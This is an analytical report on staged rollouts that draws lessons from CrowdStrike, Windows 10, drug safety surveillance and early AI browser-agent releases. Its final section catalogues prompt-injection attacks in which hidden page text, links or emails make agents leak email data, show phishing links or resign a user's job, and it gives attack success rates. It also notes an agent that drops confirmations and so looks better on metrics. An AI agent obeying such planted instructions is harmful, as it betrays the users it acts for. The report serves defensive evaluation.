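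Davidovič and Beyer conclude that the service has probably prevented hundreds of outages serious enough to require a formal review, and that such reviews are noticeably more common among groups that do not use it. This difference suggests that the service helps, but teams that adopt canaries may also be more careful in other ways.

CloudKitchens's experience gives some idea of what canary analysis adds to staging. The company already released each new version to three regions in turn, with an hour's wait between them. Engineers could stop a release if they noticed a problem in the first region, but they often didn't notice, and many bad releases reached the third. Once the company added canary analysis, which automatically compared each new version with a control group, it caught several dozen bugs a month.

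The company then improved its checks. It caught 82% more bad releases in the third quarter of 2025 than in the second, while running only 28% more canary releases. It blocked more than 1,100 releases in the third quarter. Dauginis and Chen say that many of these could have affected users, which implies that others would not have. Early versions of the system also rolled back many good releases because the metrics were unreliable. The company now checks a random sample by hand and uses a language model to classify the rest, but Dauginis and Chen do not publish the error rates.

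### CrowdStrike's unstaged update

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. These were less than 1% of all Windows devices, but the crashes disrupted hospitals and airlines. CrowdStrike used staged rollout for only one of the two kinds of update it sent to customers.

CrowdStrike released new versions of its sensor, the program that watches for attacks on each computer, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that a second kind of update, called Rapid Response Content, skipped these stages. It consisted of configuration data describing suspicious behaviour for the sensor to look for, and CrowdStrike wanted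 to distribute it quickly as threats changed.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a sensor version released in February. The definition of a new type of detection rule had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. In CrowdStrike's tests, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the sensor never had to read the missing value. The first four rules of this type, which CrowdStrike released in March and April, also had a wildcard in that field and caused no trouble.

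One of the rules released on 19 July required a particular value in the 21st field. When the sensor tried to read that field, it read past the end of its list and Windows crashed. The earlier successes had contributed to CrowdStrike's decision to release the new rules, but they provided no information about this fault because the old rules could not have triggered it on any computer.

Releasing the new rule to a small group first would almost certainly have exposed the problem. An affected computer crashed the next time Windows notified the sensor of a certain kind of communication between programs, so the test would not have required thousands of users or a week of data. Monitoring would have had to treat any computer that suddenly stopped reporting as a warning, because a crashed machine may be unable to send an error report.

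CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. It did little for those already affected, many of which were stuck in a loop of crashing and restarting. Ten days later, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update, a difference close to the normal weekly variation.

Customers who deliberately ran older versions were not necessarily safe either. The faulty rule affected every sensor version from February's onwards, so a company that stayed one or two versions behind could still receive it. The company had delayed updates to the program but not to the data that controlled it. Something similar can happen with AI agents, because a provider can change an agent's instructions or the model behind it without changing the app on the user's computer.

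CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a canary group and then to successive rings. After each step it waits and examines data from customers' computers before continuing, and it rolls back any rule that causes trouble. Customers can also decide where and when to install the rules. To repair the underlying weakness, the company changed the sensor to check that a value exists before reading it, and its tests of each type of rule now put a specific value in every field. The sensor's check prevents this particular crash even if a bad rule reaches everyone. Staging is still useful because it limits the damage from faults that nobody has thought of.

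### The file deletions in Windows 10

Microsoft's October 2018 update to Windows 10 deleted some customers' files, even though it had gone through early testers and a limited first release. Some people had moved standard folders, such as Documents, to another location, and after the previous update they found an extra, empty copy in the old place. To fix this minor annoyance, Microsoft added code to remove the empty copies. Microsoft's *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018) explains that this code, combined with another change, also deleted old folders that still contained files.

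Microsoft released the update on 2 October and paused it two days later. Only people who had clicked "check for updates" could get it, so relatively few had installed it. Microsoft said that 0.01% of installations led to reports of actual data loss. At that rate, releasing the update to all 700 million devices that used Windows 10 each month would have led to about 70,000 reports. The limited release therefore prevented a great deal of damage, although some users had reported the fault before the release.

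These were members of the Windows Insider programme, volunteers who install unfinished versions of Windows. Windows Central's *How a major bug in the Windows 10 October 2018 Update slipped* dates their reports to months before Microsoft finished the update. Xia and colleagues put the programme's membership at more than a million. If only 100,000 members had installed the faulty version and reported losses at the later rate, Microsoft would have received about ten reports. The group was large enough to reveal the failure, but Microsoft did not recognise it from the reports.

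One of the two explanations comes from Windows Central's unnamed sources, who said engineers saw the reports but mistook them for an older, harmless problem. For two years, a few people a month had complained of missing files after an update, when Windows had actually logged them into a temporary account and their files were safe in their usual one. Microsoft had already added a message explaining this, so the engineers assumed the new complaints had the same cause.

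The other explanation is that the reports never stood out. Microsoft's Feedback Hub, where volunteers report problems, relied on people finding an existing report and voting for it. MacSurfer's *Windows 10 1809 bungle* quotes Rafael Rivera, who follows Microsoft closely, as saying that there were many reports of data loss with few votes each. A feature meant to group similar reports automatically had failed. Fortune (2018) likewise reported that nobody flagged the issue because it seemed to affect few people.

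Both explanations could be correct, since most of the reports may have gone unnoticed and engineers may have misread the ones they saw. Windows Central's version depends on anonymous sources, while Rivera described reports he could see. Either way, ranking problems by number of complaints was a poor way to find a rare but serious one.

Microsoft also skipped a stage, Release Preview, whose members received the final version on 2 October, the same day as the public. The version had gone to the Fast ring of volunteers on 18 September and the Slow ring on 20 September, according to Microsoft's *Announcing Windows 10 Insider Preview Build 17763* (2018). The Register's *Windows 10 1809* (2018) criticised the omission that week, before Microsoft paused the update. A further stage might have produced more reports, but Microsoft would still have had to recognise them.

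Microsoft responded by letting people rate a problem's severity when they report it, so that a few reports of lost files could get more attention than hundreds about a misaligned icon. Windows Central pointed out that users might exaggerate the severity. Microsoft released the corrected update to volunteer testers on 9 October and resumed the public release on 13 November.

Microsoft reported that day, in *Windows 10 Quality approach for a complex ecosystem* (2018), that customer service calls had been falling for three years and that the previous update had the best user ratings of any version of Windows 10. Neither figure was likely to reveal a fault that affected one installation in 10,000.

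According to the same post, Microsoft had begun using machine learning to choose which devices to offer an update first, favouring those on which it was likely to work well. This spares people trouble, but it also makes a lack of early problems weaker evidence that the update will work on the remaining devices.

### Why agent failures evade ordinary metrics

CrowdStrike's update stopped computers from working, so the failure was obvious. The Windows update left computers working but some folders missing, so Microsoft depended on users to notice and explain what had happened. Many of the worst agent failures are also easy to miss because the system keeps working.

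A monitor can count crashes without any record of what the user wanted, but it can identify a wrong purchase or a leaked file only by comparing the action with the user's intention. For example, if an agent orders the wrong model of printer cartridge for a user, the shop accepts the payment, the agent reports that it has finished, and the provider's system records a completed task with no errors.

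A worse agent may even have better metrics. One that stops asking for confirmation will probably finish more tasks in less time. Dauginis and Chen have seen something similar in ordinary software. A new version, running as a canary, changed the format of some data. The old version couldn't read the new format, so it had more errors than the canary, even though the canary had caused the problem.

CloudKitchens now also tracks whole operations across its services and compares how often they succeed and how long they take. To do the same for the cartridge, a provider would have to track the purchase until the user kept or returned it. That might take weeks, while a canary for ordinary software often lasts hours.

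Recent guidance adapts the canary method to language-model systems. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends applying a change in a model's instructions to 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours while monitoring response times, error rates and user feedback. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) proposes sending about 10% of traffic to the new version and automatically scoring the content of its answers, because a change that does well on a prepared set of documents may do badly on unusual real ones. For agents, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests rolling back after an alert about leaked data or an abnormal pattern of tool use.

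A new version might, for example, delete three times as many files as the old one. This abnormal pattern would be a valuable warning of a frequent fault, but one wrongly deleted folder among thousands of legitimate deletions would hardly change the total.

Rare failures are also hard to detect with automatic scoring. Suppose a second model checks every task done by the email agent from the previous section, which misdirects a file once in 50,000 tasks. The checker recognises every leak but also wrongly flags 1% of harmless tasks, so in 50,000 tasks it will flag about 500 harmless ones and one leak. The leak raises the share of flagged tasks from 1% to 1.002%, a difference too small to detect in a canary of reasonable size, so people would have to examine all 501 flagged tasks to find the leak.

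Some developers therefore test for particular failures before any user has the new version. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) presents a system that checks for problems standard software tests miss, such as unsupported claims and subtle safety violations. The system then recommends promoting, holding or rolling back the release. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports initial evidence that tests aimed at specific risks can find deterioration that doesn't show up in overall scores. Such tests can also check whether an agent makes the wrong purchase, but only if someone has anticipated that failure.

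*Test Before You Deploy* also points out that when a company builds agents on another company's model, the provider may change the model without announcing a new version. If that happens during a canary release, both groups get the changed model, so comparing them will not reveal its faults. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) warns that even when the model is fixed, users' behaviour and tools keep changing, so a version that passed its checks may later fail. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that there has been little formal study of canary releases for models under these changing conditions.

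Agents also make it harder to keep the canary and control groups separate. Google's engineers warn that a canary's reply to one request can change the user's next request, which may go to the old version. Agents can affect each other much more directly. If an agent in the canary group puts a wrong date in a shared calendar, a colleague's agent in the control group may book a flight for that date. The error then appears in both groups, so the comparison makes the new version look safer than it is.

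## What does the record of newly approved medicines show?

Few software companies publish the problems they missed during staged releases. But drug regulators announce new warnings and withdrawals, so researchers can count how often a serious risk is discovered after approval and how long that takes.

### Three phases of trials, then everyone

Before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a new medicine for sale in the United States, the company must test it on progressively larger groups of people. According to *Step 3*, an FDA guide to clinical research, phase 1 involves 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, and lasts several months. Researchers use it to find a tolerable dose and any immediate side effects. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and lasts up to two years. Phase 3 involves 300 to 3,000 patients, lasts one to four years, and provides most of the safety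 data.

About 70% of drugs pass phase 1, a third of those pass phase 2, and 25–30% of those pass phase 3, so about 6% pass all three. The public never takes the drugs that fail, some of which don't work well enough and some of which cause harm.

Approval is the last decision to widen access to a drug. Doctors can then prescribe it freely, and the number of people taking it can rise from a few thousand to millions without another stage. After approval, patients depend on post-marketing surveillance, the continued collection of evidence on the drug's harms.

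### Why trials miss harms

*Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) counted the people who had taken at least one dose of each of 498 medicines before the European Union approved it between 2011 and 2023. The median was 1,787 for ordinary medicines and 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. If none of 1,787 people has a particular reaction, the rule of three excludes only rates above about 1 in 600. At that rate, there would be about 1,700 cases among a million users.

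The median number of people studied before approval, across all the medicines, fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017 onwards. Much of the fall probably reflects a change in the kind of medicine companies develop. *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* gives a median of 1,708 for ordinary medicines approved from 2000 to 2010, close to the figure for the later period. But orphan medicines rose from about 20% of approvals in the earlier period to 35% in the later one.

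Few people take a new drug for long before it is approved. An international guideline in use since 1995 recommends that at least 1,000 people try a long-term medicine before approval, 300 of them for six months and 100 for a year. Bouwman and colleagues point out that the guideline gives no reason for these numbers. If none of the 100 suffers a harm that takes a year to develop, the true rate could still be 3%. In the United States, only 46% of approvals in 2015–2017 had at least one main trial lasting six months, up from 26% two decades earlier, according to *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval*.

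Trial participants also differ from later patients. Duke-Margolis (2019), a health-policy institute, notes that the FDA may learn of new reactions once people unlike the participants take the drug. Trials often exclude people who have other illnesses or take other medicines. If a trial excludes everyone who takes a second drug, it can't detect a dangerous interaction between the two. Similarly, if an email agent's first users are all programmers, they may never run into its trouble with payroll files.

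Early results can be biased as well as imprecise. *Longitudinal changes in the relative toxicity of FDA-approved oncology therapeutics* compared the first and updated reports of the same cancer trials. The first reports systematically underestimated the new drug's toxicity relative to the alternative, and delayed reactions are one likely reason. The study recommends scheduling safety reviews by how much of the drug patients have taken instead of by date. Otherwise, a drug that few people use can reach its review with hardly any new evidence.

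### What came to light after approval

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) covers all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, with a median follow-up of 11.7 years. It counts three kinds of event: withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent warning on an American drug label) and safety communications, in which the FDA alerts doctors and the public to a risk.

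They found 123 events affecting 71 drugs, or 32%. Only three were withdrawals; 61 were boxed warnings and 59 were safety communications. The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years, and a quarter of first events came after more than six years.

Biologics, which are made from living cells or organisms, had events at 1.9 times the rate of other drugs. The rate was 2.2 times as high for drugs with accelerated approval, which FDA can grant on preliminary evidence of benefit, and 1.9 times as high for drugs that FDA approved close to its deadline. Fricker reports on the cancer news site ecancer that 60% of psychiatric drugs had an event, compared with 21.4% of drugs for cancer and blood diseases.

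These ratios are imprecise. For accelerated approval, the data are consistent with anything from 1.2 to 4.2 times the usual rate. Drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the event rate of other drugs, so a quick review does not in itself predict trouble. Perhaps the FDA finishes quickly when the evidence is straightforward.

This study counts regulators' decisions as events, so a drug without one may be safe or may have escaped attention. In *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017), Downing said the analysis could not show whether FDA was identifying the right number of problems. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that closer attention finds more of them. FDA had required follow-up studies to confirm the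 benefit of all 52 cancer drugs in the sample. Of the 13 drugs whose follow-up studies also had to analyse safety, 12 later received a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39.

The newer counts look worse than Downing's at first sight.

| Study | Drugs | What counted | Drugs affected | Time to first event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downing and colleagues | 222 new drugs, approved 2001–2010 | Withdrawals, boxed warnings, safety communications | 32% | 4.2 years (median) |
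| Mooghali and colleagues | 52 cancer drugs with accelerated approval, 2011–2020 | The same, plus ordinary label warnings | 69% | 2.2 years (median) |
| *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* | 214 orphan drugs, 1999–2018 | Any safety-related label change | 69% | – |
| The same study | The same drugs | Boxed warnings and suspended or ended sales | 14.5% | 4.0 years (mean) |

Most of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. At most 12 of the 52 cancer drugs (23%) had an event of the kinds Downing and colleagues included. That is close to the 21.4% for cancer and blood disease drugs in the older group, although some of the newer drugs have had less time for problems to appear. There is therefore no clear sign that serious risks are missed at approval more often in newer drugs.

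Serious warnings also tend to follow milder ones. *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* found 19 boxed warnings that FDA added after approval to drugs in this large class of biologics. In 14 of the 19 cases, the label already carried an ordinary warning about the same risk, so a doctor who read it closely could have known about the risk years earlier.

On this record, trials stop nearly all the drugs that would otherwise have to be withdrawn from the market. The risks they miss usually change who should take a drug or how carefully, rather than lead to its withdrawal. But even a few withdrawals can involve many people. California Healthline's *One in Ten Prescription Drugs Either Pulled from Market, Get Label Warning* reports that almost 20 million Americans had taken at least one of the five drugs banned between September 1997 and September 1998.

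### Vioxx, 1999 to 2004

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller for arthritis that was supposed to be easier on the stomach than older drugs. The FDA approved it on 20 May 1999.

The first strong sign of heart risk came from a Merck trial called VIGOR, in which 8,076 patients took either rofecoxib or an older painkiller, naproxen. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* reports that rofecoxib roughly halved serious stomach injuries, but that more of the patients taking it had heart attacks. The heart attack rates were 0.5% for rofecoxib and 0.1% for naproxen, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*. FDA received these results in June 2000, 13 months after approval. Because no patients in the trial took a placebo, the investigators could suggest that naproxen had protected patients' hearts and that rofecoxib had not harmed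 them.

In February 2001, FDA staff prepared two reports on possible heart problems. According to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, scientists urged the agency to demand further safety trials, but it asked only for precautions on the label. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes how outside researchers reanalysed VIGOR in 2002 with unpublished data from the FDA's files and found a statistically significant excess of serious events. A warning about heart attacks and strokes was added to the label that April.

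Doctors also had incomplete information. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports that Merck's published account of another trial left out some participants' deaths. In September 2004, a trial called APPROVe compared rofecoxib with a placebo and found more heart attacks and strokes after 18 months of treatment. Because the comparison was with a placebo, naproxen could not explain the result. Merck withdrew the drug that month.

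More than 80 million people had taken rofecoxib. In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) multiply that number by the 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients in APPROVe, which gives a possible 1.3 million extra heart attacks or strokes worldwide. This is probably much too high, because many people take painkillers only briefly, and the same researchers found a raised risk only after three months of continuous use. Graham and colleagues (2005) had earlier estimated a number on the order of 100,000 for the United States alone.

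Moslemzadeh and colleagues tested how early ordinary medical records could have revealed the danger of rofecoxib. For British patients who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure, they compared each patient's use of the drug in the three months before the event with use in earlier three-month periods. Comparing patients with themselves removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as genes or a history of smoking. This method showed a significant association two years after launch. A second method, which compared these patients with other rofecoxib users of the same age and sex, took three years.

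There are two reasons to doubt the two-year result. When a drug is new and its use is growing, any patient is more likely to be taking it in a later period than in an earlier one, even if the drug is harmless. This may have inflated the first method's estimate of the risk, which was almost four times the normal level after two years but 1.8 times over the whole period. The researchers also knew which drug and which harm to look for. Three years is a safer estimate, and the evidence would still have come more than two years earlier than it did.

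But the FDA already had a signal in June 2000. Most of the delay came after that, while a harmless explanation seemed plausible. It ended only when the APPROVe trial's comparison with a placebo ruled that explanation out. Microsoft's engineers may have made a similar mistake in 2018, when they reportedly attributed complaints of deleted files to an older, harmless fault.

### Voluntary reports and active surveillance

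After approval, regulators rely heavily on doctors and patients to report harm they suspect a drug has caused, but most of it goes unreported. In 2006, Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared reports with the reactions known to have occurred. According to *Why are there deadly drugs?*, they found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported.

With a detection probability of 6%, about 17 reactions occur, on average, for each one that reaches the regulator. In the earlier calculations, the email agent had four failures for each one reported.

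Even severe reactions can go unreported. Over six years, Canada's monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. But *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, which cites that figure, also describes an Australian centre that reported 72% of severe skin reactions among 81 patients. Local practice therefore varies widely, which the median of 94% doesn't show.

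Voluntary reporting works worst for harms that were already common, because each case has an ordinary explanation. Patients in the British rofecoxib study were 74 on average, and a heart attack at that age doesn't make a doctor suspect a drug the way peeling skin does. Reports also don't show how often a drug causes harm, because the regulator doesn't know how many people took it without trouble.

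The FDA processed about six million reports a year on all the products it regulates, using seven databases. In 2026, it began to replace those databases with a single system that publishes reports immediately instead of every quarter. This lets outsiders spot patterns sooner, but only among reported reactions.

The outcry over Vioxx helped bring about a national system for detecting harms in health-care data. Congress ordered FDA to build it in 2007, and the agency launched the Sentinel Initiative a year later, according to *Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes*. Sentinel relies mainly on insurance claims, which record prescriptions and treatments whether or not anyone suspects that a drug caused harm.

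*An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (Sentinel Operations Center, 2025) describes how the system works. Insurers keep their own records but convert them to a common format. When FDA has a question, the centre sends every insurer the same program, and each runs it on its own data and returns only summary results. The records contain 371 million patient identifiers, including those of 129 million people whose insurers are still adding data.

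In one case, the FDA noticed a published account of an infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously low during treatment with the beta-blocker nadolol. It used its Sentinel database to find out how many children took beta-blockers and how often their blood sugar fell dangerously low. The results, together with other evidence, led to new warnings on the drugs' labels.

Sentinel has been better at checking suspected harms than at finding new ones. From 2022 to 2024, FDA advanced 86 studies through the system. They contributed to four label changes and one withdrawal, and 17 led FDA to conclude that no action was needed. By December 2025, FDA had also searched for unsuspected harms from eight products, according to its *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025). Up to 2024, these searches produced two statistically significant alerts, and FDA closed both without a full evaluation.

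Insurance claims also lack clinical detail, so researchers can't use them to answer some questions. Even a large dataset is of limited use without a comparison group. South Korea has required companies to study patients after a drug is approved, but none of the 24 studies in *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* had one. If 2% of patients in such a study fall seriously ill, researchers can't tell from the study how many would have fallen ill without the drug.

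### Waiting seven years

In response to this uncertainty, the American consumer group Public Citizen began advising people in 1999 to avoid most new drugs for five years after approval. It extended the period to seven years in 2002 (Worst Pills, Best Pills, *New Research Results on Safety of Newly Approved Drugs*, 2002). The rule exempts "breakthrough" drugs with a documented advantage over older ones.

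*The seven year rule for safer prescribing* sets out the group's evidence, a study of 548 drugs that the FDA approved from 1975 to 1999. The study estimated that a new drug had a 20% chance of receiving a new boxed warning or being withdrawn within 25 years. Half of these changes came within seven years, as did 15 of the 16 withdrawals.

By these figures, about one new drug in ten receives a serious warning or is withdrawn during the seven-year wait. Someone who follows the rule avoids those problems but is still exposed to the half that emerge later. Vioxx shows how much the length of the wait can matter. Merck withdrew it after five years and four months, so the original five-year rule would have let patients start taking it in its last four months on the market, while the seven-year rule would have kept them off it.

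One of Public Citizen's own examples is evidence against relying on a seven-year wait. FDA approved the diet drug sibutramine in 1997, and it stayed on the market until 2010, so a patient who waited seven years could still have taken it for six. Public Citizen blames FDA for acting slowly on known evidence. That may be fair, but it also means that time on the market does not by itself prove a drug safe. Most of the drugs that Spanish authorities withdrew had been on sale for decades, according to *Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency*.

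The main objection to the rule is that patients who wait also go without the new drug's benefits. Suppose a new drug prevents one more serious illness a year per 1,000 patients than the old one does. Over seven years, 1,000 patients who wait would have seven more serious illnesses than if they had switched immediately. If the drug has a one in ten chance of a hidden harm as large as that of Vioxx, 16 cases per 1,000 patients, waiting prevents an average of 1.6 cases, so it does more harm than good. If the new drug is no better than the old one, patients lose nothing by waiting, and waiting is clearly right.

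Public Citizen's exception follows this reasoning, but to use it, patients must know at the start which drugs are better. When Public Citizen applied the rule to the diabetes pill Januvia, *Is Januvia next?* (2007), a post on the doctor's blog KevinMD, treated it as advice against new drugs in general. Drugs with accelerated approval are the hardest to judge. The FDA allows them early because patients with serious diseases may not be able to wait, yet Mooghali and colleagues note that many cancer drugs approved this way are never confirmed to help patients. These are also among the drugs with more safety events.

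### How far the comparison with agents holds

An agent's failure often takes only seconds, whereas rofecoxib's harm took months of use. A thousand users can also give an agent 20,000 tasks in a week, so people can discover accidents much faster than most drug reactions. Slow harms, such as the gradual loss of a skill, are an exception.

Agents also leave logs. FDA needed a new national system, Sentinel, to connect prescriptions with heart attacks, but an agent's provider may already know which version acted, when, and with what permissions. The provider also knows how many tasks drew no complaint, so it can calculate rates. However, an agent's log may record every click and still end before anyone discovers that the purchase was wrong, whereas the insurance claims in Sentinel show that a patient had a heart attack but contain little detail about the circumstances.

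An AI provider can also respond faster than FDA, because it can switch an agent off for everyone at once, remove a single permission or correct the fault. No one can correct a fault in a tablet, and FDA's most common responses, a warning or a restriction on use, depend on doctors and patients to change what they do.

Despite these advantages, evidence about an agent is harder to accumulate because the agent changes. Evidence about a drug accumulates for years because later tablets contain the same substance as the first. If a provider replaced an agent's model every two months, it would go through 25 versions in 4.2 years, which is how long a drug's first safety event typically took to occur. Some faults carry over from one version to the next, so old evidence keeps part of its value, but a provider can't tell how much without new tests.

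A drug can gain new groups of users even if the drug itself doesn't change. The FDA approved ustekinumab for psoriasis in 2009, Crohn's disease in 2016 and ulcerative colitis in 2019, and it planned separate Sentinel studies of serious infections for the two bowel diseases. It has completed the Crohn's disease study, but the ulcerative colitis study was still in progress at the end of 2024. A provider that lets a calendar agent make payments has a similar reason to collect new evidence, even if the model is unchanged.

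Because drugs have no attackers, seven years of safe use by millions of people is good evidence about the eighth year. The rate of a drug reaction depends on the patients and how they take the drug. An AI agent's clean record does not give the same assurance about prompt injection, because attacks can increase once criminals learn of a weakness. Publishing a detailed warning about a weakness also carries a risk, since it informs attackers as well as users.

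Drug companies must pass reports of harm to the regulator, while the laws that require AI developers to report incidents are newer and narrower. Even so, *Transnational pharmacogovernance* found that FDA had never used its power to fine companies that failed to complete promised safety studies, and a company can't pass on a reaction that no doctor or patient has mentioned. If trained professionals report so few of the harms they see, a feedback button in an agent's menu will probably miss most failures. Sentinel lets FDA look for harms without depending on the manufacturers, but an agent's logs normally belong to the company whose product is in question.

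The closest equivalent to Vioxx would be an agent that makes a common problem slightly more common. Suppose 5% of people miss a bill in any month, and an agent that manages their mail raises this to 5.5%. With 10 million users, that is 50,000 extra missed bills a month, but most people would blame themselves. By the formula for comparing two groups, the provider would need about 30,400 users with the agent and as many without it to detect the change reliably. It would also need to know who had missed a bill, and to make the comparison before everyone had the agent.

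## What have limited releases of AI agents caught?

The record for AI agents is shorter than the one for medicines, and most of it comes from companies' announcements and the people who found the flaws. In the published cases, company testers and outside security researchers, rather than ordinary early users, found nearly all the flaws.

### The releases and the known failures

Since January 2025, several companies have opened an agent to a limited group first.

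| Product | First release | Later stages |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (OpenAI), an agent that uses a web browser | Pro subscribers in the United States, January 2025 | ChatGPT agent, its successor, reached a broader group from 17 July 2025 |
| Comet (Perplexity), a browser with a built-in agent | Max subscribers and some people on a waitlist, 9 July 2025 | Everyone with a desktop computer, 2 October 2025; Android phones, 20 November 2025 |
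| Claude in Chrome (Anthropic), a browser extension first called Claude for Chrome | 1,000 Max subscribers, 26 August 2025 | 10,000 subscribers, 16 September; the rest of the Max waitlist, 29 September; all Max subscribers, 24 November; all paid plans, 18 December 2025; general availability in 2026 |
| Atlas (OpenAI), a browser with a built-in agent | 21 October 2025 | – |
| Actions in Edge (Microsoft), an agent in the Edge browser | Volunteers who switched it on, 23 October 2025 | – |
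| Dots (OpenAI), personal agents that work in the background | Pro subscribers, late September 2026 | Some Plus subscribers, November 2026; all Plus subscribers, 2 December 2026 |

Four of the six releases began with subscribers to the company's most expensive plan, which cost $100 to $200 a month. A high price keeps the group small, but it favors heavy users and doesn't keep out anyone with a reason to pay. One researcher bought a month of Pro for $200 to attack the agent (Embrace The Red, *ChatGPT Operator*).

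The next table lists the main published failures of these agents. Most are demonstrations of what could go wrong rather than cases of harm to customers.

| Date | Product | Failure | Found by | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By January 2025 | Operator | Serious mistakes in 13% of early tests, such as emailing the wrong person | OpenAI | Before release |
| 2025 | Operator | A hostile web page could steal the user's data | An independent researcher | Limited preview |
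| April 2025 | Comet | A hostile web page could copy the user's Gmail messages | A security firm that Perplexity had hired | Before release |
| By July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 16 of 110 attacks exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds | Testers recruited by OpenAI | Before release |
| 25 July 2025 | Comet | A hidden comment on a web page could give away the user's account | Engineers at Brave, a rival browser company | Limited release |
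| By August 2025 | Claude in Chrome | 23.6% of prompt injections succeeded without safeguards | Anthropic | Before release |
| 27–28 August 2025 | Comet | A malicious link could send out email and calendar data | LayerX, a security company | Limited release |
| 1 October 2025 | Comet | Nearly invisible text in a screenshot could command the agent | Engineers at Brave | Last day of the limited release |
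| December 2025 (published) | Comet | Hidden instructions in shared documents could make the agent display phishing links | ActiveFence, a security company | After public release |
| December 2025 (published) | Atlas | A malicious email could make the agent resign from the user's job | OpenAI's automated attacker | After launch |

Outside security researchers found all four flaws that surfaced during limited release. None of the ten cases was discovered through a criminal attack on a customer.

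### Claude in Chrome

Before the pilot, Anthropic's testers ran 123 prompt-injection tests covering 29 attack scenarios, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that safeguards, such as asking the user to confirm a purchase, reduced the rate to 11.2% when the agent worked autonomously. On a separate set of attacks that exploited browser features, such as hidden form fields, the rate fell from 35.7% to zero.

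Anthropic's executives considered the 11.2% attack success rate measured in the laboratory too high for a wide release, so the first stage stayed small. If one task in 10,000 met an attack and each user gave the agent 20 tasks a week, 1,000 users would suffer about one successful attack a month at that rate, while 10 million would suffer more than 2,000 a week.

By the same arithmetic, the pilot's 1,000 users would meet about two attacks a week, far fewer than Anthropic could stage in an afternoon, which limits what the company could learn from them. PPC Land said the pilot was meant to gather real-world safety data before wider release, but Anthropic has published little about those data. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* says that the company trains its models against a library of attacks collected from automated attackers, hired testers and monitoring of real use. Any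 attack that succeeds against a current model is added to the library. Real use therefore contributed something that internal tests had not, but Anthropic does not say how many attacks came from it or whether any had harmed a user.

In November 2025, Anthropic moved the extension from research preview to beta and opened it to all Max subscribers, saying that improved resistance to prompt injection had informed the decision. The figures it published at the time came from its own testing, in which an automated attacker made 100 attempts in each test environment, combining techniques known to work. Depending on the model, 7.6% to 11.1% of attacks succeeded with the safeguards from the original launch, and 1.4% to 2.4% succeeded with the new ones.

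This is the clearest published case of a known failure delaying a wider release. The release reached all Max subscribers 90 days after the first stage began, and other paying customers after 114 days. The reasons for the two September expansions are less clear, because Anthropic has not tied them to a published attack rate.

The agent also changed as the cohort grew. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* show that the expansion to 10,000 users brought longer tasks that continued when the user switched to another tab. The next expansion brought a new default model, and another replaced it 16 days later. In November, users gained the option to approve a plan once and let the agent carry it out without further permission. A month without incidents among the first 1,000 users was therefore weak evidence about the agent that everyone else received, which had a different model and more freedom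 to act.

The general release went further by letting the agent approve its own actions by default, after a classifier (a second program that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) checks that each one matches the user's request. Users can still choose to approve actions themselves.

Anthropic retired its original test because no attack in it succeeded against the newest models, even without extra safeguards. The company then had professional attackers supply stronger attacks for a new test. On that test, 17.6% of the attacks that reached Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, compared with 3.8% for Claude Opus 5. With the latest safeguards, no attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios.

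The new test also changes how the November 2025 decision looks. In that month's test, Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards then available allowed 1.4% of attacks through. Against the new test's stronger attacks, the figure was 16.7%. The two tests also differ in set-up and grading, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. But an attack success rate clearly depends on the attacker, and today's zero could also rise against stronger attacks. Even against the same attacks, zero has a margin of error. If Anthropic had made 1,000 attempts, for example, the rule of three would put the upper bound at 0.3%.

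Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* still tells customers that the extension "carries inherent risks".

### Perplexity Comet

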